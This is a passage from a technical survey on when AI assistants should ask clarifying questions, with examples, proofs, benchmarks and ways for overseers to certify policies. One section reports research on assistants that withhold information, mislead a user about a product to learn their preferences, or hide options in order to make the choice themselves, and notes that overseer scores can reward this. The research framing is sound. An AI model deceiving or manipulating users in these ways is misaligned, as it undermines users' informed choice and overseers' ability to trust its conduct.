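1. The robot infers the shape from that person's block, as before, but occasionally makes a mistake in its reply.
2. The person anticipates this. Someone who wants the first shape now does slightly better with a block at the side, because the robot might add another there by mistake. Someone who wants the second does slightly better with a block on top, after which the robot makes fewer mistakes.
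3. The robot treats each block as a deliberate signal, and so learns the shape with certainty.

They prove that this procedure finds an optimal joint plan in any game they call action-separable. In such a game, the person's best signals for one objective are never the best for another, and sending them carries no penalty. The pair therefore gets as much reward as if the robot had known the objective from the start. The bound from perfect information is usually loose, but here it is exact, so the overseer can use it to certify the joint plan. The program checks the conditions itself, in time proportional to the number of objectives times the number of actions for each party. The flight example fails the second condition because a careful reply takes effort.

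Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the resulting robot corrigible because the person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. But the proof assumes that the person responds to arbitrarily small advantages. If the person expects the robot to make a mistake 1 percent of the time after a block at the side, the signal is worth only about 0.02 to someone who wants the first shape. The published test is a calculation for the block example and had no human participants.

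### Why an optimal assistant may hide information

Extra information never lowers a single decision-maker's expected reward, leaving aside what it takes to get it. But Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant with the same goals as the person may have reason to withhold information from them. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effects and reward but give the person a more informative signal. They identify three reasons an assistant might take such an action.

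The first is that the assistant knows something it can't tell the user. A user wants to install one of several versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. If one of three versions is compatible, removing the other two raises the user's chance of picking the right one from 1/3 to 1.

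The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it has no private information, or if it can send the user any message without any drawback. In practice, messages take time to read and users may misunderstand them. The reason also disappears if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal joint plan without interference in this broader sense.

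The assistant's second reason to deceive the user is to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it were built around graphics chips, and the user's choice reveals which kind they prefer. The assistant can then use this in later decisions without asking each time. If the user picks whatever looks best at the moment, this deception can be the assistant's best response. The reason disappears if the two can send each other messages freely or if the user plays optimally. However, optimal play may require an odd convention, such as choosing the first computer to express a preference for graphics chips.

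The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. In the standard model that Emmons and colleagues use, people err more often when the options are closer in value. With their parameters, the user earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Neither party has private information in this example.

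They also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one attribute that the person sees and another that the assistant may see. When the assistant saw none of these other attributes, hiding products only lowered the reward. When it saw them for two products and the person chose almost at random, it did best to hide four products and so make the choice itself. This raises the calculated average reward from about 1.00 to 1.21.

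### Judging questions by their answers

An overseer who scores each question by how much its answer reveals could therefore approve the wrong behaviour. In the example with the two computers, the user's choice reveals a lot about the preference that matters later if the assistant's description is false, but nothing if it is honest. This score would therefore reward the assistant for misleading the user. A ban on hiding information would prevent this, but it would also rule out the short list of compatible software.

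To tell these cases apart, the overseer has to look at the assistant's whole policy and at what the user knows about it. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who knows the policy and the model can still form calibrated, though less certain, beliefs when the assistant hides things. This guarantee doesn't cover users who don't know the policy, and an overseer can't tell from a transcript whether the user knows it.

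### When the two sides want different things

Assistance games assume a shared reward, but an assistant may also have to ask someone with other interests, such as a travel desk that earns commission on expensive flights. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, study such cases. A principal commits to a policy, asks a respondent for information and recommends an action. The respondent may lie or ignore the recommendation if that pays better. (Economists call the respondent the agent.)

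Finding the principal's best policy is PSPACE-hard in general, because POMDPs are a special case. It stays hard even if the principal sees the whole state and only has to decide what to tell the respondent. If their interests are exactly opposed, the principal should say nothing. The principal's value then depends on how well the respondent can do alone, and working that out means solving a POMDP.

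In that case the best policy is obvious and only its value is hard to compute. Gan and colleagues also construct a problem in which the policy itself is hard to find. The respondent chooses between a POMDP that gives the principal no reward and a game in which the principal can give as much help as it likes. More help reduces the principal's own reward, so the principal should give just enough for the respondent to prefer the game. It can't work out that amount without knowing the value of the POMDP. The voucher argument depends on the same comparison.

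The problem becomes tractable if both sides learn, at the end of each step, the true state and everything that happened. The future then depends only on the previous state and actions, so an algorithm can work backwards from the final step, tracking the pairs of values that the two sides could still obtain. It finds a policy within ε of the best in time polynomial in the size of the model, the horizon and 1/ε, and under that policy the respondent does best to tell the truth. If the probabilities are unknown, a learning algorithm keeps each side's total shortfall over T episodes to about T^(2/3), provided the respondent is truthful while the algorithm learns.

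Both sides must learn the state, because the problem stays hard if only the principal learns it. If the state were a fixed preference, this requirement would make further questions pointless, because the first step would reveal the preference. The requirement suits hidden facts that change and soon become known, such as whether today's flight was full.

### When the overseer is also the one who answers

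Often the overseer is the user, who answers the assistant's questions and then judges the result. Suppose a colleague knew that the user's morning meeting had moved, but the assistant never asked the colleague. The user doesn't see the answer the colleague would have given, so they can't tell what it would have been worth. Buyers can't judge what information is worth before they see it, a similar problem known as the inspection paradox.

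Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, start from a proposal by Weiss and colleagues in which a language model inspects information for the buyer and decides whether to buy it. They point out that inspection isn't enough if the seller leaves out context. In their example, an event has a probability of 0.1, a seller's claim raises it to 0.4, and additional context lowers it to 0.2. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the buyer's expected gain is 0.31 from the claim alone and 0.04 from the claim with its context. A seller whose payment depends on this gain earns more by withholding the context.

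Their remedy is to let the model consult the market again before it buys, for instance to ask whether a claim is misleading. Buying that answer can prompt another consultation, down to a fixed depth. The model keeps everything it buys for use in later decisions. They prove that no other protocol that uses only purchased information for the final decision gives the buyer a higher expected value, as calculated before the offers are known.

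A related mechanism is meant for training AI systems. Copies of one system take turns adding information until none expects to gain by adding more. A human evaluator then uses everything revealed to judge how much each copy improved the decision, and rewards it accordingly. In equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the others add nothing.

This can still suppress the right answer. Suppose a true claim would improve the decision by 1, a misleading objection takes little effort to raise, and answering that objection takes 100 units of effort, measured on the same scale. The first copy won't make the claim, because defending it would take more effort than the improvement is worth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this failure and leave open how large the resulting loss can be.

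The proofs also assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities and that the evaluator updates them perfectly. A user who doesn't know how one claim bears on another cannot reliably calculate the rewards. The training mechanism requires copies with identical information, and their number must have no fixed limit because a fixed group could collude. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working market server but report no measurements of how well it values information.

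Even if these assumptions hold, the market can provide value estimates only for information that someone offers. If nobody offers the colleague's answer, the user gets no estimate of its value, and therefore no upper bound on the value of a policy that would have asked for it.

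## How close to the best do current agents' questions come?

In a simplified model where researchers could compute the optimum, one rule for asking did on average 0.07 percent worse than the optimal policy. For language-model agents in open-ended conversations, most of the evidence shows only that one method beats another, so how far they are from the optimum is unknown.

The flight assistant that asks once beats one that books immediately by 0.25 and falls 0.03 short of the optimum, but an overseer who has only the QMDP bound can certify only that the assistant is within 0.20 of the optimum.

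### Assistants that beat other methods

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built the one-step rule into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. The assistant estimates the value of a question by simulating the user's answers and rating the response it could give after each one.

They first tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, two other methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as theirs did. One chose questions for the information they would yield, and the other asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. An ordinary GPT-5.4-mini agent asked very few questions at higher levels of reasoning effort, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly.

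In the second test, an assistant planned meals for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. A model trained specially for the task satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR satisfied about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, it only matched that assistant, though it asked one eleventh as many questions. The extra 6 points therefore came from the examples rather than from better questions.

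Both tests include a reference agent that has access to the right answer or the user's true preferences. This agent is a language model and can make mistakes, so its score is not a proven upper bound.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a household robot to decide when to ask. The robot helps a simulated person over several days. At each of 12 hourly steps a day, it infers what the person is trying to do and what help they need, and it may ask about either before it acts. He and colleagues report that it helps more accurately than robots that never ask. They also propose a score called Clarification Utility:

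U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This score can reward the wrong policy. The table applies it to the flight example, treating each booking as one step.

| Policy | Value | Clarification Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Ask once | 0.750 | 0.40 |
| Ask until a lead of two, at most three times | 0.780 | 0.27 |

Clarification Utility ranks the three policies in exactly the wrong order because it counts each question as heavily as a whole step of assistance. A robot that is right at least half the time without asking can never raise its score by asking one question at every step. A high score is therefore poor evidence of a small optimality gap when questions carry a low penalty.

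### Information gained per question

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, compared questions with a theoretical ceiling. In their version of the game Battleship, a "captain" looks for ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or puts a yes-or-no question to a "spotter", who sees the whole board. A language model translates the question into a short program. Running that program on many possible boards gives the probability p that the true answer is "yes". If the spotter's answer is wrong with probability ε, the expected information gain in bits is

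H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures the uncertainty about an event with probability x. The gain is largest when p is 1/2, so no question can gain more than 1 − H(ε) bits. In the flight example, where answers are wrong 20 percent of the time, the ceiling is 0.28 bits, and the first question reaches it.

Some models often asked questions whose answers they could already have worked out. These made up 18.5 percent of the questions from Llama 4 Scout, a small model, and 14.6 percent of those from GPT-4o. Generating several candidate questions and picking the one with the highest expected gain almost eliminated such questions. Grand and colleagues report that this method raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits, to 94.2 percent of the ceiling. When they combined it with similar calculations for choosing where to fire and when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's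 win rate rose from 8 to 82 percent against human players and from 0 to 67 percent against GPT-5. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may ask better questions without such help.

The ceiling depends on how accurately the spotter answers. GPT-4.1 answered 75.2 percent of a set of human players' questions correctly when it replied directly, and 90.9 percent when it reasoned step by step and wrote a program to find the answer. If errors are independent and equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, this raises the ceiling from 0.19 to 0.56 bits. A captain with a poor spotter can therefore gain more from getting more accurate answers than from asking better questions.

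A policy may be far from optimal even if every question it asks reaches the ceiling on information gain, because that measure ignores the payoffs and the cost of asking. In the flight example, a third answer would still yield 0.07 bits after two matching answers, although it couldn't change the booking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that a question can yield a lot of information that is irrelevant to the task.

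Grand and colleagues choose between asking and firing by looking one step ahead, and they don't claim that the result is optimal. They cite Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's hardness result as a reason not to plan further ahead. The win rates therefore show which captains play better, but not how well the best possible captain would play.

### Testing beliefs, forecasts and decisions separately

Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, models an agent as a POMDP and proposes separate tests for each stage of its decisions:

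- **Beliefs:** Events to which the agent gives a probability of 0.8 should happen about 80 percent of the time. The tester also calculates the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better.
- **Forecasts:** The agent's predictions should correlate with later outcomes.
- **Policy:** The agent's policy should be worth more than a benchmark policy.
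- **Objective:** The reward that the agent maximizes should match what the organization wants.

The belief test could help an overseer whose answer model is wrong. When a user repeats their first answer, the booking assistant's stated confidence is 94 percent, but it is right only 80 percent of the time. A few dozen conversations with known outcomes would probably reveal this gap.

None of the four tests gives an upper bound on the optimality gap, because comparing an agent with a benchmark policy can give at most a lower bound. Dixon also defines a policy error, the difference between the agent's action and the optimal one, but an overseer must already know the optimal action to calculate this error.

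In Dixon's case study, an agent manages a portfolio of nine assets. Each month a language model estimates the probabilities of five market conditions, and the agent invests accordingly. The agent's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 1.68, against 1.26 for a portfolio with equal amounts of each asset. The agent doesn't choose what to ask, so the study doesn't test a query policy.

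The agent beat its benchmarks even though its beliefs scored worse, for all five conditions, than constant probabilities equal to the observed frequencies. On average it gave "crisis" a probability of 0.55, though that label fitted only 33 percent of the periods. For "inflation shock" the average was 0.165 and the frequency 0.167, which Dixon describes as almost perfect calibration, but stating 0.167 every month would have matched the frequency too, with a slightly better Brier score (0.139 instead of 0.142). An agent would need hindsight to know these frequencies, and Dixon's labels are only approximations based on later returns.

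### Several agents that share one person

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, compare their policy with a computed optimum. They study several agents that work for one person, such as a procurement manager with one agent for each purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information, say the longest acceptable delivery time, but can do some of its work without it.

In each period, an agent can search old records for the information or do one unit of its other work. It can also submit a question and keep working or searching while it waits. The person is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question. If an agent finds the information first, it withdraws its question.

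Each unfinished task adds a delay cost w per period. Each search costs c, each submitted question costs κ and each answer costs η. The best policy minimizes expected total cost, and a policy's optimality gap here is how far its expected total cost exceeds that minimum.

The records contain the information with probability p, and if they do, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

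q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

This falls with each failure unless p is 0. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left needs only two thresholds. The first is the number of failures after which it should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for an answer. A waiting agent should search, whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

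q(k) · (η + w/a) > c.

The left side is the chance of success times what a success would save, namely the cost of the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods.

Suppose w and η are 1, c is 0.1, a and α are 0.5 and p is 0.6. A waiting agent should then search until it has failed five times. If κ, the cost of submitting a question, is 1, the agent should ask at once. It should ask after three failures if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. The threshold for asking can therefore be lower or higher than the threshold for ending the search while waiting.

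An agent can do better by asking sooner when it has other work to do. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the records have a 50 percent chance of containing the information, and one search settles whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so it needs the person to answer half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately, because it can do that work while the person answers. Asking immediately raises the probability that the person has to answer to 75 percent.

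Allowing agents to withdraw questions can have the same effect. With the same numbers, it raises the probability of an answer from 50 to 75 percent but lowers the expected total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. An overseer who judged agents by how rarely they asked would prefer the arrangement without withdrawal, despite its higher expected cost.

### Why ranking the questions one by one fails

A simple way to coordinate the agents would be to give each question a priority based on its own task and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such ranking is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available and the agents have no other work:

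- Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search succeeds with probability 0.75.
- Task B has a delay cost of 1, and a search succeeds with probability 0.10.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and a search can't succeed.

The table gives the lowest expected total cost for each choice of first answer.

| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | |
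| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only tasks A and B, the person should answer A's urgent question first. With C added, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. The person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, since that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A ranking that scores each task separately puts A and B in the same order in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

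Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the first two in 2.0 percent of cases and changed the optimal decision in 0.8 percent.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

The number of joint states multiplies with each additional task, so exact planning soon becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP), which solves only problems with one or two tasks exactly. Let Vᵢ be the minimum cost of task i if it has the person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the minimum cost of tasks i and j if they share the person. The extra cost of sharing is

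Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ.

PCP estimates the total future cost by summing Vᵢ over all tasks and Δᵢⱼ over all pairs. In each period, it picks the plan that minimizes the immediate cost plus the expected future cost under this estimate.

Suppose two agents have nothing left to do but wait for answers, their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so the cost of sharing is 2.

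PCP is exactly optimal when at most two pieces of information are still missing. If no search can succeed and the person has to supply everything, PCP's cost is at most twice the minimum. No one has proved a fixed limit like this for cases where searches can still succeed.

Wang and colleagues compared PCP with the exact optimum in 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks. They varied the amount of other work, the person's availability, and the cost and reliability of searches.

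| Policy | Average gap | Largest gap | Average saving from using PCP instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | |
| PCP without the costs of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

PCP was exactly optimal in 56 percent of the cases. It saved 18 to 31 percent compared with the three common rules, but most of that saving doesn't depend on coordination, because a policy that plans each task well and ignores the others comes within 1.24 percent of the optimum on average.

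For larger problems, with up to 48 tasks, PCP was compared only with other policies. Its saving over the policy that ignores sharing grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48, but this doesn't show that PCP stays within 0.07 percent of the optimum. Its average gap from the optimum was 0.04 percent with three tasks and 0.09 percent with four, and two points are too few to predict the gap with 48.

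### Certifying a particular case

Wang and colleagues also give a certificate that doesn't require knowing the minimum cost. At every state that any plan could reach, a program compares PCP's cost estimate with the estimate from looking one period ahead. If the two never differ by more than 5 percent of that period's delay cost, PCP's cost is at most 1.05 / 0.95 ≈ 1.105 times the minimum.

The certificate was computed for 815 of the 864 cases. The median certified ratio was 1.17, although PCP's true ratio never exceeded 1.019. Checking all the states the certificate requires takes about as much work as computing the optimum, so the method saves an overseer very little work.

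An overseer can certify a policy much more quickly when the person has to supply all the missing information. Suppose 12 tasks each have nine units of work left and a delay cost of 1, there are no fees, and the person is always available. No task can finish in fewer than nine periods, so every policy costs at least 12 × 9 = 108. A formula from the proof of the factor-of-two guarantee shows that PCP costs at most 174. The overseer therefore needs only a little arithmetic to certify that PCP costs at most about 1.61 times the minimum.

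The true minimum is 114. PCP achieves it if it breaks ties between equally good-looking plans by having a question answered. If it breaks them by waiting, its result is 163, 43 percent above the minimum. Any two questions can wait without causing a delay, so the pairwise estimates don't show that twelve questions can't all wait. The certificate of 1.61 is valid for both versions of PCP, so it doesn't show which one is optimal.

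### A test with language-model agents, and with wrong probabilities

Wang and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out simulated purchases. Each agent had to find the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery limit. A successful search returned a document with the limit, mixed in with outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the person. PCP or one of three other policies determined when the agent searched or asked, so the experiment didn't test the model's own judgment about when to ask.

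The agents made no mistakes in their 640 supplier choices, so all differences in cost came from coordination. Each of the four settings had ten sets of four tasks. PCP had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other policies in one. Its average saving over the policy that ignores sharing was largest, at 11.2 percent, when the person was rarely available and search costs were high. That saving varied widely among the ten sets, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points, but the average was close to the 9.4 percent the model predicts.

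PCP requires estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. It also assumes that every answer is correct, whereas answers in the flight example can be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong probabilities on 144 of the four-task cases. With correct inputs, PCP's average gap was 0.10 percent. The most harmful error they tried, underestimating the person's availability by 0.2, produced an average gap of 0.74 percent and a gap of 10.3 percent in the worst case. The policy that ignores sharing did better than PCP under that error, with an average gap of 0.53 percent.
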